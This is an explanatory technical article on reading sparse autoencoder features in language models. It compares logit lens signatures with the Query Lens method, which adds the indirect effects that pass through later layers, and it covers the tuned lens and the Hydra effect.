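# Reading sparse autoencoder features through their indirect effects on output tokens

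## What a sparse autoencoder feature is and how it gets a description

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that reconstructs a language model's internal activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry is called a feature. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by analysing its internal computation, because a feature often has one recognisable theme where a single neuron has several. Training gives each feature an index number and two vectors but no name, so someone has to work out afterwards what it represents. An SAE can have tens of thousands of features at every layer.

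One way to describe a feature that takes little compute is to list the output tokens it makes more likely. The usual method leaves out what the model's later layers do with the feature. Newer methods include this, and for some features the two lists have almost nothing in common. Following a vector through a transformer, the design shared by all the language models discussed here, helps explain how that can happen.

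### From tokens to logits

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. At each position, it outputs a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The model gives tokens with higher logits a higher probability of coming next.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described what happens in between as a series of additions to one running vector. The model first looks up a vector for each token, the embedding. That vector is the start of the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. A layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions, so that the vector at the current token can pick up something from an earlier one. The MLP block (for multilayer perceptron; many papers call it the feed-forward layer) works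 on each position separately. Leaving out a normalisation step, layer $l$ does this:

$$h^l_{\text{mid}} = h^l_{\text{pre}} + R^l_A(h^l_{\text{pre}}), \qquad h^l_{\text{post}} = h^l_{\text{mid}} + R^l_M(h^l_{\text{mid}})$$

Here $R_A$ and $R_M$ are the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks, and $h^l_{\text{post}}$ becomes the input of the next layer. After the last layer $L$, the unembedding matrix $U$, which has one column per vocabulary token, converts the stream into logits $y = U^\top h^L_{\text{post}}$.

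Each block only adds its output to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the embedding and every earlier block's output. A vector that layer 0 adds stays in the stream, and is part of every later block's input, unless one of them adds its negative.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

Neurons, the entries in the hidden layer of an MLP block, are poor units to study because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

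Superposition is a common explanation for why a single neuron's activity looks like a jumble. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) describes the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in activation space. The space can hold far more directions than neurons if the directions overlap a little, and this works as long as few features are active at once. Each neuron then takes part in many directions, so its activity reflects many features.

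Superposition may not be the only reason a neuron responds to unrelated contexts. Bricken and colleagues give a toy example with one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common contexts, each with a different correct next token. If the neuron fires in only one context, the model predicts that context's token correctly and guesses among three tokens in the others, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If it fires in two contexts, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$. Training reduces loss, so it favors the ambiguous neuron, even though the example involves no superposition. Partly for this reason, they gave up trying to train models with unambiguous neurons and instead looked for better units in models that were already trained.

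### The SAE equation

An SAE does this in three steps. Take a residual stream vector $h$ with $d$ entries. The encoder, a matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$, produces one number per feature. A nonlinearity $f$ sets most of those numbers to zero. The decoder, a matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$, turns the survivors back into a vector of the original size:

$$\hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(W_{\text{enc}}^\top h)$$

Both matrices have $d$ rows and one column per feature. SAEs used in practice also add bias terms, which don't affect the argument. The simplest choice for $f$ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A Top-K SAE keeps the $K$ largest numbers and sets the rest to zero.

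For the ReLU version, Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, give the training loss as

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|_2^2 + \alpha \,\|f(W_{\text{enc}}^\top h)\|_1$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises having many active features. Raising $\alpha$ makes fewer features active at once, so they are easier to interpret, but the reconstruction is less accurate. Top-K SAEs don't need the second term because $K$ sets the number of active features directly.

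The dictionary is much larger than the vector it describes. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model, has a residual stream with 768 entries. *Query Lens* (Lee, Bang et al., 2026) used a Top-K SAE with about 32,000 features per layer for this model, or more than forty features per entry.

Written column by column, the same equation is easier to interpret. Let $k_i$ be column $i$ of the encoder and $v_i$ column $i$ of the decoder. Then

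$$\hat{h} = \sum_i a_i\, v_i, \qquad a_i = f(\langle h, k_i\rangle)$$

The activation $a_i$ measures how strongly feature $i$ is on, and it depends on the inner product of the residual stream with the encoder vector $k_i$. The feature contributes $a_i v_i$ to the reconstruction, where $v_i$ is its decoder vector. The decoder vector is the same for every text, and only $a_i$ changes. Most activations are zero, so most features add nothing to the reconstruction.

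The hat on $\hat{h}$ indicates that the reconstruction is approximate. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the variance in MLP outputs existing SAEs recover. They got 70% in a middle layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B and 59% in one of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. These percentages do not carry over to the residual stream SAEs above, which work on a different part of the model, but an SAE's reconstruction always misses some of the activation.

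### Keys and values

Lee and colleagues call the encoder vector the feature's key and the decoder vector its value. (Attention blocks have keys and values of their own, which are something else.) The vocabulary comes from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, who were writing about ordinary MLP blocks. They wrote the block, with $x$ as a row vector, as

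$$\text{FF}(x) = f(x K^\top)\, V$$

and pointed out that this is nearly the formula for a key-value memory, an older design in which a network compares its input with a set of stored keys and returns a weighted mix of the matching values. The one difference is that the older design normalises the weights so that they sum to one. Geva and colleagues credit Sukhbaatar and colleagues with noticing the resemblance in 2019. Their own contribution was to look at what a trained model keeps in the memories.

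Geva and colleagues sampled ten keys per layer from a 16-layer model with 4,096 keys in each layer. For each key, they retrieved the 25 text beginnings from the training data that matched it best, and asked graduate students in language processing to look for patterns that recurred in at least three of them. The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. Keys in the lower layers mostly matched surface patterns, such as texts ending in the word "substitutes". Patterns in the upper layers had more to do with subject matter, such as television series. Geva and colleagues treated each value, which contributes to the layer's output, as a ranking of the tokens likely to come next.

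An SAE has the same algebraic form, so each of its features can also be split into a key and a value. The key determines when the feature turns on, and the value is what the feature then adds to the stream. The training loss measures how well the SAE reconstructs the activations and doesn't depend on the model's output, so it doesn't force a feature's key and value to be about the same topic.

If an MLP block is already a dictionary of keys and values, training a second dictionary needs a justification. Ye and colleagues tested MLP units and SAE features on the same benchmarks and found similar scores, with SAE features slightly better on some measures and slightly worse on others. They also compared the MLP's units with the features of a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that is trained to imitate an MLP block, and found that most transcoder features had no close counterpart among the MLP's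 units. This is a reason for caution about treating a dictionary entry as a part of the model. The entry can still be described by its effects on the output, because any vector added to the residual stream has such effects, however it was chosen.

### Descriptions from activating texts

Researchers usually describe a feature with the procedure that Geva and colleagues used for keys. They run the model over a large body of text, record how strongly the feature is on at each token, collect the passages where it is strongest, and have a person or another language model summarise what those passages share. In Ye and colleagues' version of the standard check, a language model writes the summary and then predicts, from the summary alone, whether the feature is on in passages it has not seen. SAE features from the middle of Gemma-2-2B scored 0.78 on average, where 1 would mean perfect prediction,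 though scores varied a good deal.

A description based on the passages that activate a feature most strongly can be very accurate. One feature in the small model studied by Bricken and colleagues responds to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. The share of Arabic tokens rose with activation strength, from 25% where the feature was barely active to 98% at high activations. A description based on the strongest activations can therefore fit the weak ones much less well.

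Lee and colleagues name two limits of the method. The first is that finding the right passages requires running the model over a lot of text, and researchers sometimes cannot get suitable text, for example for privacy reasons.

The second, more serious limit is that the activating passages show what triggers a feature but not how it affects the output. Anyone who wants to steer a model by turning a feature up needs to know that effect. A feature might fire reliably on legal text but have hardly any influence on the next word, or it might promote something other than more legal text. Bricken and colleagues raised this worry about their own features, since an SAE learns only from activations and could in principle pick up structure in the training text that plays no part in the model's computation. They therefore tested the effect on the output separately, and for the Arabic feature it agreed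 with the description.

Other evidence suggests that the worry is justified. Ye and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs found meaningful-looking features in transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing. They also trained simple classifiers to recognise properties of a text, such as its sentiment, from a few units. The classifiers were right 85% of the time with SAE features from Gemma-2-2B and 80% of the time with units from a random transformer. A random network's output is noise, but it still passes on plenty of information about its input. So a feature's triggers can be described well even when the feature has no function.

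In practice, researchers still rely mainly on the input side. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles, 2026) says that they characterise features almost exclusively by the tokens that activate them most or by their decoder vectors.

### Token signatures

Using the decoder vector avoids both limits. Because the vector is a fixed direction, one can rank the whole vocabulary by how strongly that direction favours each token and keep the top tokens. These form the feature's token signature, a short list of tokens that a given method assigns to the feature. Lee and colleagues use 25 tokens. A signature from the decoder vector concerns the output and requires no search for activating passages. Encoder vectors also have signatures, but these concern the input.

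The list may not mean anything to a reader. For example, Lee and colleagues give two signatures for feature 4209 at layer 0 of GPT-2 Small. One comes from the logit lens, the usual method, which multiplies the decoder vector by the unembedding. It contains fragments such as "ried", "stru" and "gie", a row of angle brackets, and "soDeliveryDate", which looks like a leftover from computer code. "Biologist" and "ecology" also appear, but they are a weak basis for a description. The other signature comes from their own method, Query Lens, and contains "forestry", "deforestation", "tree", "zoo" and "WWF", along with "forest" in several spellings.

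They had a language model, GPT-5-nano, rate each list from 0 to 10 for how closely its tokens fit a single theme. The fragments got a 3 and the forestry words a 9. Of the twelve tokens that the paper prints from the forestry list, nine contain the string "forest", because the vocabulary has separate entries for a word with and without a capital letter or a leading space. The list therefore holds fewer distinct ideas than its length suggests, and the repetition probably helped its rating. More importantly, the rating measures only coherence, so a list can score high and still be wrong about what the feature does. Only an experiment on the running model can show whether feature 4209 makes talk of forests more likely.

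The two lists differ because the logit lens measures only a feature's direct effect on the logits, while Query Lens measures both its direct and indirect effects. The direct effect is the change the feature makes through the residual stream alone. The indirect effect is the change it makes by altering what later attention and MLP blocks add to the stream. The distinction hardly mattered for the Arabic feature in the one-layer model, because only the unembedding came after the block containing it. But feature 4209 is in the first of GPT-2 Small's twelve layers, so its effect can also pass through the eleven later layers.

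## The direct effect: multiplying a feature by the unembedding

People first used the logit lens to read whole residual stream vectors, and only later applied it to SAE features. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist (2020) multiplied the vector after each layer of a 48-layer GPT-2 model by the unembedding matrix, which normally converts only the final layer's vector into logits. The top-ranked tokens often made sense long before the final layer. After the words "GPT-3, an", some intermediate layers ranked "enormous" or "massive" first. Some very early layers gave nonsense such as "Garland".

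A transformer's design doesn't guarantee that multiplying a feature by the unembedding will give a meaningful result. A model could rotate the vector at every layer and still compute the same output, but the intermediate vectors would then give meaningless results. nostalgebraist gave two reasons why trained models mostly don't do this. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so a direction keeps its meaning unless there is a reason for training to change it. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, also favours many small changes over a few large ones.

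The next step was to apply the lens to weights. Multiplication by $U^\top$ is linear, so the logits of a sum are the sum of the logits, and one can read any vector that a block adds to the stream on its own. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) did this for the value vectors of MLP blocks and asked graduate students to look for patterns in each vector's top 30 tokens. In GPT-2, 37% of the tokens belonged to some pattern. The figure was 16% for random vectors with the same mean and spread, so people find some patterns even in the top tokens of a meaningless direction. For semantic patterns alone, the figures were 24.9% and 4%.

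Bloom and Lin (2024), in *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, applied the same multiplication to SAE decoder vectors. For a feature with decoder vector $v$, the scores are

$$s = U^\top v$$

Each token's score is the inner product of $v$ with that token's column of $U$, and the top 25 tokens form the signature.

### Activation strength and the final normalisation

A feature with activation $a$ adds $a v$ to the stream. Multiplying by the unembedding gives $U^\top(a v) = a\,U^\top v$, so the activation scales every token's score by the same factor. The order of the tokens is therefore the same for any positive $a$, which is why a feature can have one signature for all texts.

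The argument leaves out the normalisation step just before the unembedding, which Lee and colleagues also omit for brevity. In GPT-2 this step is

$$\text{LN}(h) = \gamma \odot \frac{h - \bar h}{\sigma(h)} + \beta$$

where $\bar h$ and $\sigma(h)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of $h$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Suppose the final stream is $h = r + a v$, where $r$ is everything other than the feature. The feature's share of the logits is then

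$$\frac{a}{\sigma(h)}\, U^\top\big(\gamma \odot (v - \bar v)\big)$$

The mean subtraction and $\gamma$ can change which tokens rank highest, but they are the same for every text. The division by $\sigma(h)$ depends on the text, but it scales the feature's contribution to every logit equally. So the contribution ranks tokens in the same order on every text, though this order may differ from that of $U^\top v$.

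The change in the logits when the feature turns on is slightly different, because adding $a v$ also changes $\sigma(h)$. This rescales the contribution of $r$, and that part of the change varies from text to text. This rescaling has a negligible effect if $v$ is nearly perpendicular to $r$ and $a$ is small. It matters more when someone steers a feature to a very high value.

Researchers handle the normalisation in different ways. *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) applies it to the decoder vector before multiplying by the unembedding. Geva and colleagues compared the top 30 tokens of GPT-2's value vectors with and without this step. On average, the two lists shared 64.5% of all the tokens that appeared on either one, or about 23 or 24 tokens out of 30. That is probably enough to keep a theme recognisable, but a few tokens near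 the bottom of a signature may depend on whether the normalisation is applied.

The scores are logits, and their effect on probabilities is exponential. The ratio between the probabilities of tokens $A$ and $B$ is $e^{y_A - y_B}$, where $y_A$ and $y_B$ are their logits. Ignoring the normalisation, a feature with activation $a$ multiplies this ratio by

$$e^{a(s_A - s_B)}$$

Making the activation five times as large raises this factor to the fifth power. If the feature had made $A$ three times as likely relative to $B$, it now makes $A$ $3^5 = 243$ times as likely. Weak activations have a much smaller direct effect on the probabilities, which may be part of why they are often harder to interpret than strong ones.

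The rule holds only for the direct path. Attention and MLP blocks are nonlinear, so their response to $5av$ need not be five times their response to $av$. The rule therefore works well for features in the last layers but poorly for an early feature like 4209. Even on the direct path, a large activation can increase $\sigma(h)$ enough to keep the factor below 243.

### What the full list of scores can add

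A signature includes only 25 scores and leaves out the rest, more than 50,000 in GPT-2. Bloom and Lin looked at the full distribution of scores for features from the layer 8 residual stream of GPT-2 Small. A typical feature's scores are roughly normally distributed, with a few outliers at the high end, often for related words. The most negative scores are usually uninterpretable.

To find features that depart from this pattern, they computed the standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis of each feature's scores. Standard deviation measures how widely the scores spread. Skewness measures asymmetry, and is positive when the long tail is on the side of promoted tokens. Kurtosis measures how heavy the tails are. It is 3 for a normal distribution, and higher when a few extreme tokens account for more of the spread. Plotting the three together suggested four kinds of feature, named partly after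 an earlier classification of GPT-2 neurons.

| Kind | Distribution of scores | What the feature does to tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Local context | High kurtosis, low standard deviation | Promotes a few specific tokens, such as a closing bracket or quotation mark |
| Partition | High standard deviation, low kurtosis, often two humps | Separates the vocabulary by whether a token starts with a space or a capital letter |
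| Prediction | High positive skewness, moderate standard deviation | Promotes a class of tokens, such as digits or verbs in one form |
| Suppression | Negative skewness, low kurtosis | Pushes down a class of tokens |

The boundaries between these kinds of features are loose. Bloom and Lin doubted that suppression features were clearly separate from partition features, and they gave no exact thresholds or counts for each kind. They published plots of skewness and kurtosis for every layer but did not study the other layers in detail, so the table describes only layer 8 and does not show a trend across depth.

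Their second tool, adapted from gene set enrichment analysis, tests whether a feature promotes a set of tokens chosen in advance. Biologists use the original method to check whether a group of related genes is unusually active in a sample. The test ranks the vocabulary by the feature's scores and keeps a running total from the top of the ranking down, adding at each token in the set and subtracting at each token outside it. If the set is concentrated near the top, the total climbs high early. Bloom and Lin ran this test on the 5,000 features with the highest skewness, using sets such as all-digit tokens, all-capitals tokens, four verb forms and the 300 most common boys' and girls' names.

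Feature 89 shows what the test can add to a signature. Its top tokens were pairs of capital letters after a space, which suggests a feature for two-letter abbreviations, but the test and the full distribution showed that it promoted all-capitals tokens of many kinds. Feature 5382, which promotes verbs ending in "-ing", had the highest score for any verb set. It did not promote "Viking", "Ring" or "String", which the automatic tagger had wrongly included in the set.

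Other cases show how the test can mislead. Feature 18006 scored well for both past tense verbs and past participles, which is hard to interpret because the two sets overlap. Feature 2896 scored well for boys' names, but the names in the set were not its most promoted tokens. It also promoted "Mr", suppressed words associated with women, and often fired on punctuation after "he" or "his". Bloom and Lin did not calculate significance levels or correct for the large number of tests, so a high score is better treated as a reason to inspect a feature than as a finding about it.

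Later papers use the same statistics for other purposes. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) applies kurtosis and skewness to MLP neurons. High kurtosis indicates that a neuron acts strongly on a small set of tokens, and the sign of the skewness indicates whether it promotes or suppresses them. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) predicts the side effects of steering from the size of a feature's score vector, its entropy (how evenly the scores are spread over tokens) and the share held by the top tokens. It does not compare absolute sizes across model families, because Gemma-2-2B passes its final logits through a function that compresses large values. This work supports summarising the full score list, but it does not test the four kinds of SAE feature.

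Bloom and Lin warned that a feature's direct contribution to the logits does not capture its whole effect, but they did not establish how misleading that contribution might be. Query Lens goes further than their method on this point.

### Why early features are hard to read

The logit lens requires a direction to mean the same thing in the middle of the model as at the end, but training pushes only the last layers towards this. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) explains that an earlier layer can store a concept along whatever direction suits the computation that follows, and later layers can rotate, amplify or mix it before it reaches the output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) also attributes the logit lens's uninterpretable results in early layers to this change of coordinates.

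Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, measured the change. For each layer of Pythia 12B, a 12-billion-parameter model, they computed how the entries of the residual stream vary together across texts. These patterns were less alike the more layers separated them, and they often changed sharply just before the output.

A feature's decoder vector $v$ may affect the output mainly through later blocks. An early feature can have a large effect because a later MLP block has keys that match it, even if $v$ has no strong inner product with any column of the unembedding. The logit lens would still produce a signature, because sorting the scores always gives a top 25. Even if GPT-2's 50,257 scores were independent draws from a normal distribution, and so carried no information about the feature, the top 25 would typically all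 lie more than three standard deviations above the mean and look like outliers.

Early vectors can also give a readable list for the wrong reason. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so a vector that still encodes the current token can give that token a high score. One of Bloom and Lin's features fires on women's names and has them among its top tokens, but they could not tell exactly what it was doing, partly because of the shared matrix. Belrose and colleagues found something similar when they applied the logit lens to whole hidden states. In the language models BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token was often the input token in more than half the layers.

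Geva, Caciularu and colleagues found recognisable patterns in the top tokens of MLP value vectors at every layer of GPT-2, so depth is not the whole explanation. The patterns covered between 20% and 65% of the top tokens, depending on the layer. Some early vectors do point towards tokens, but the logit lens gives the same kind of list for vectors that don't, which makes it difficult to tell them apart.

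### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues tried to correct for the change of coordinates by learning a translation for each layer. Their method, the tuned lens, replaces the logit lens formula with

$$\text{TunedLens}_l(h) = U^\top\, \text{LN}(A_l h + b_l)$$

The matrix $A_l$ converts directions at layer $l$ into those used at the end of the model. The offset $b_l$ makes up for the average of what the later layers would have added, which the logit lens sets to zero. Training adjusts only $A_l$ and $b_l$, so that the distribution read from layer $l$ matches the model's final distribution as closely as possible. It starts with $A_l$ equal to the identity matrix and takes 250 steps. Training the lenses for all layers takes under an hour on a machine with eight GPUs.

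The tuned lens was a large improvement over the logit lens on whole hidden states. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the average probabilities that the logit lens gave to tokens differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits at most layers, which means that it systematically favoured some tokens over others. By the same measure, the final outputs of a small Pythia model and one about 75 times larger differed by 0.0068 bits. The tuned lens had much less of this bias and also predicted the next token better across the models tested.

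Bloom and Lin suggested making a tuned lens version of their feature analysis. Lee and colleagues later tried the tuned lens on SAE features, scoring tokens by $U^\top(A_l v + b_l)$, and found it no better than the plain logit lens at identifying the tokens that steering promotes. They attribute this to the tuned lens being trained on full residual stream vectors, each a dense combination of many active features, whereas a single decoder vector has a different length and structure.

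The mismatch could distort the token ranking through the offset $b_l$, which is the same for every feature in a layer, so $U^\top b_l$ adds the same token scores to all of them. For a full stream vector, this correction is about the right size. If $v$ is much shorter, the offset could dominate the ranking and make unrelated features look alike. The offset also doesn't belong in a measure of what the feature changes because, ignoring normalisation, subtracting the tuned lens reading of $h$ from its reading of $h + av$ cancels $b_l$ and leaves $a\,U^\top A_l v$. Dropping the offset would still leave $A_l$, which was fitted to combinations of features that occur together in real text.

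Another objection would apply even if the lengths matched. Petrowitsch and colleagues report an argument by Gurnee and colleagues that the tuned lens's training objective is correlational rather than causal. Training rewards the map for predicting the final output from the hidden state, whether or not the later layers use the same information to produce it. Suppose a prompt asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has. A middle layer might represent "heart", but the map gets a better training score by turning that representation into "four". Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the answer on prompts like this one, with unstated intermediate steps.

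Belrose and colleagues had anticipated part of this worry and run two causal tests. In the first, they searched for the directions that most affected the tuned lens's output, then erased each one from the model's hidden states. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's effect on the lens and its effect on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model. In the second, they replaced the part of the hidden state that most affected the lens with the corresponding part from another text. At every layer of Pythia 160M, the resulting changes in the tuned lens's output resembled the changes in the model's output somewhat more closely than the logit lens's changes did.

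These results make it unlikely that the tuned lens relies mainly on information the model ignores. They don't rule out skipping ahead, because the model can use a direction to represent "heart" while the lens decodes it as "four". The results also concern directions chosen for their influence on the lens. An SAE's decoder vectors are instead trained to reconstruct activations, and many of them may point in directions where the learned map is much less accurate.

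## The indirect effect: carrying a feature through the later layers

The tuned lens learns its translation from examples, but anyone who has the model can calculate how its later layers respond to a feature. Lee and colleagues do this with derivatives. Their score combines the direct and indirect effects, so the two must be defined so that together they cover the feature's entire effect on the logits without overlapping.

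### Direct, indirect and total effects

The terms "direct effect" and "indirect effect" come from causal mediation analysis, which separates the part of an effect that passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator, from the part that does not. If a drug prevents strokes partly by lowering blood pressure, blood pressure is a mediator. The reduction in strokes due to lower blood pressure is the drug's indirect effect, and the rest is its direct effect.

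*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to transformers by treating the network's computation as the causal graph. An intervention sets one activation to a new value and recomputes everything after it. The total effect is the resulting change in the output. The direct effect travels along the path straight from the activation to the output, and the indirect effect travels along all the other paths.

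For an SAE feature, the mediators are the outputs of the later attention and MLP blocks. Let $M(a)$ be the sum of what those blocks add to the stream when the feature has activation $a$, and let $r$ be everything else in the stream at the feature's layer. Without the final normalisation, the logits are

$$y(a) = U^\top\big(r + a v + M(a)\big)$$

Now raise the activation from $a$ to $a'$. The total effect is $y(a') - y(a)$, and its two parts are

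$$\text{direct} = (a'-a)\,U^\top v, \qquad \text{indirect} = U^\top\big(M(a') - M(a)\big)$$

One measures the direct effect by changing the feature from $a$ to $a'$ while freezing the later blocks' outputs at $M(a)$. For the indirect effect, one keeps the feature's own contribution at $av$ and sets the later blocks' outputs to what they would have been at $a'$.

The direct and indirect effects add up exactly to the total effect. In other applications they often don't, because the cause and the mediator can interact. For example, a drug might work only in patients whose blood pressure has already fallen. In a transformer, the contributions add in the residual stream. The final normalisation does create an interaction, since its scale $\sigma(h)$ depends on both the feature and the later blocks, but McGrath and colleagues removed it by fixing the scale at its value from the unmodified run.

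Elsewhere in interpretability, "indirect effect" often means the effect of a change of input that passes through a component, with the input change as the cause and the component as the mediator. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, describe activation patching, which replaces one component's activation with its value from a different run, as a way to estimate that component's natural indirect effect. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) scores units such as SAE features this way, using pairs of inputs, and credits the term to Judea Pearl's 2001 work. Under this definition, the path from a feature straight to the unembedding counts towards the feature's indirect effect, because the input's influence passes through the feature. Lee and colleagues treat the feature itself as the cause, so for them the same path is the direct effect.

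### Deriving the Query Lens score

The definitions above work for a change of any size, but the result depends on the size, and each calculation requires a new run of the model. Lee and colleagues instead use the derivative, the rate at which each logit changes as the feature's activation rises slightly.

Raising the activation of a feature at layer $l$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ adds $\varepsilon v$ to the stream after that layer. The attention block of layer $l+1$ then receives a slightly different input, and its output changes by about $\varepsilon J_A v$. Here $J_A$ is the block's Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives that says how a small change in its input changes its output. The block adds its output to a stream that still contains $\varepsilon v$, so the total change after the block is

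$$\varepsilon v + \varepsilon J_A v = \varepsilon\,(I + J_A)\,v$$

The identity matrix $I$ represents the residual stream carrying $v$ past the block unchanged. The MLP block of the same layer receives this new change and treats it the same way, which gives $\varepsilon\,(I + J_M)(I + J_A)\,v$. Repeating the step for every layer up to the last one, multiplying by the unembedding and dividing by $\varepsilon$ gives

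$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial a} = U^\top\left[\prod_{k=l+1}^{L}\big(I + J^k_M\big)\big(I + J^k_A\big)\right] v$$

with the factors for later layers further to the left. The result has one entry per vocabulary token. This is the Query Lens value score. The same formula works for a transcoder, because a transcoder feature's decoder vector also enters the stream at the end of its layer.

Writing out the Jacobian of an ordinary MLP block shows what the block does with a feature. Let neuron $j$ have key $k_j$ and value $w_j$, so that the block's output is $\sum_j f(\langle h, k_j\rangle)\, w_j$. Differentiating in the direction $v$ gives

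$$J_M v = \sum_j f'\big(\langle h, k_j\rangle\big)\,\langle v, k_j\rangle\, w_j$$

A neuron contributes its value $w_j$ in proportion to how well its key matches the feature's decoder vector. Lee and colleagues therefore call the feature a query to each later block and the block's reaction a response. The factor $f'$ depends on the stream $h$, and therefore on the text. With ReLU, it is 1 for a neuron that is on and 0 for one that is off, so a neuron that is off for a given text has no influence on the score there, even if its key matches perfectly.

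An attention block can respond to a change in its input by passing on different information from the positions it reads and by changing how much weight it gives each position. Its Jacobian includes both effects.

### Counting the paths

For a single later layer, multiplying out the product gives

$$(I + J_M)(I + J_A) = I + J_A + J_M + J_M J_A$$

Each term is a path that the feature's influence can take. It can bypass both blocks, go through the attention block alone, go through the MLP block alone, or go through the attention block and then through the MLP block. Every further block doubles the number of paths, because each existing path can either bypass it or go through it. With two blocks per layer and $L - l$ later layers, there are

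$$2^{2(L-l)}$$

paths. For feature 4209, with eleven later layers, that makes $2^{22}$ paths, or about 4.2 million.

The logit lens drops every Jacobian and keeps only the identity term, so the score becomes $U^\top v$. Lee and colleagues describe the Query Lens score as the slope of the real model's logits at its current state, and the logit lens score as the slope in a simplified model whose later blocks do not react to the feature. After the last layer no blocks remain, so the two scores are equal.

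For feature 4209, 22 paths go through exactly one block and 705,432 go through exactly eleven, but these counts do not measure how much each path contributes. A path through ten blocks involves ten Jacobians, and its contribution may be tiny if each of them shrinks the vector. Lee and colleagues also tested a shorter version of the score that keeps only the direct path and the single-block paths.

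### An example with two coordinates

A model small enough to work through by hand shows how the rankings can differ. Its residual stream has two coordinates. The first is token A's logit and the second is token B's. A third token, C, has a column of zeros in the unembedding, so its logit never changes.

The feature's decoder vector is $v = (1, 0)$. The one block that follows has a Jacobian $J$ that sends $(x, y)$ to $(-0.8x, 1.5x)$. An MLP block with a single ReLU neuron has this Jacobian if the neuron is on, its key is $(1, 0)$ and its value is $(-0.8, 1.5)$. The block's response to the feature is $Jv = (-0.8, 1.5)$, so the total change in the residual stream is $v + Jv = (0.2, 1.5)$.

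| Effect | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Indirect | −0.8 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Total | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0 |

The logit lens ranks A first and gives B a score of zero. Query Lens ranks tokens by total effect, despite "indirect effects" in the paper's title, so it ranks B first and A second. The indirect effect alone would rank A last, below a token that the feature can't affect, even though turning the feature up raises A's logit. A signature built only from indirect effects could therefore omit tokens that the feature promotes overall.

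B would have ranked first even without any cancellation. If the block had responded to $v$ with $(0, 1.5)$, the total scores would have been 1 for A and 1.5 for B. So the change in feature 4209's signature, from word fragments to forestry, doesn't show that later layers removed the fragments. Those layers may only have promoted the forestry words more strongly.

Longer paths can matter even when a block does not respond to the feature directly. Suppose a second block has a Jacobian $K$ that sends $(x, y)$ to $(0.4y, 0)$. It does not respond to the feature itself, since $Kv = (0, 0)$, but it does respond to what the first block wrote, since $KJv = (0.6, 0)$. The four paths now contribute $(1, 0)$, $(-0.8, 1.5)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0)$, for a total of $(0.8, 1.5)$. The path through both blocks raises A's score from 0.2 to 0.8.

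### Later layers that cancel an earlier write

There is good evidence that trained models write something and then remove most of it, as with the −0.8 in the example, even though this seems wasteful.

McGrath and colleagues studied a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family on prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played professionally. They measured the direct and total effects of each attention and MLP block on the logit of the model's top token. They got the direct effect by multiplying the block's output by the unembedding. To get the total effect, they replaced the block's output with its output on other prompts and reran the rest of the model.

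The direct effect was larger than the total effect for most prompts and layers. This was unexpected, because removing a block's output should also disrupt the later blocks that use it, making the total effect at least as large as the direct effect. The two measures were also poorly correlated except in the late layers, so for most of the network, multiplying a block's output by the unembedding poorly predicted the effect of removing it.

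Their example prompts suggested two causes. When they removed the output of the attention block in layer 18, the attention block in layer 20 increased its own contribution to the same token, which partly compensated for the loss. They called this the Hydra effect, and other researchers call it self-repair or backup behaviour. Later MLP blocks also seemed to erase what attention had written. They pushed the top token down when an attention block pushed it up strongly, and pushed it down less when that block's output was removed. McGrath and colleagues called the evidence from these examples largely anecdotal before they extended the analysis to the full dataset. They measured whole blocks, which write many features at once, so their results don't show how often later layers erase a single SAE feature or compensate for its removal.

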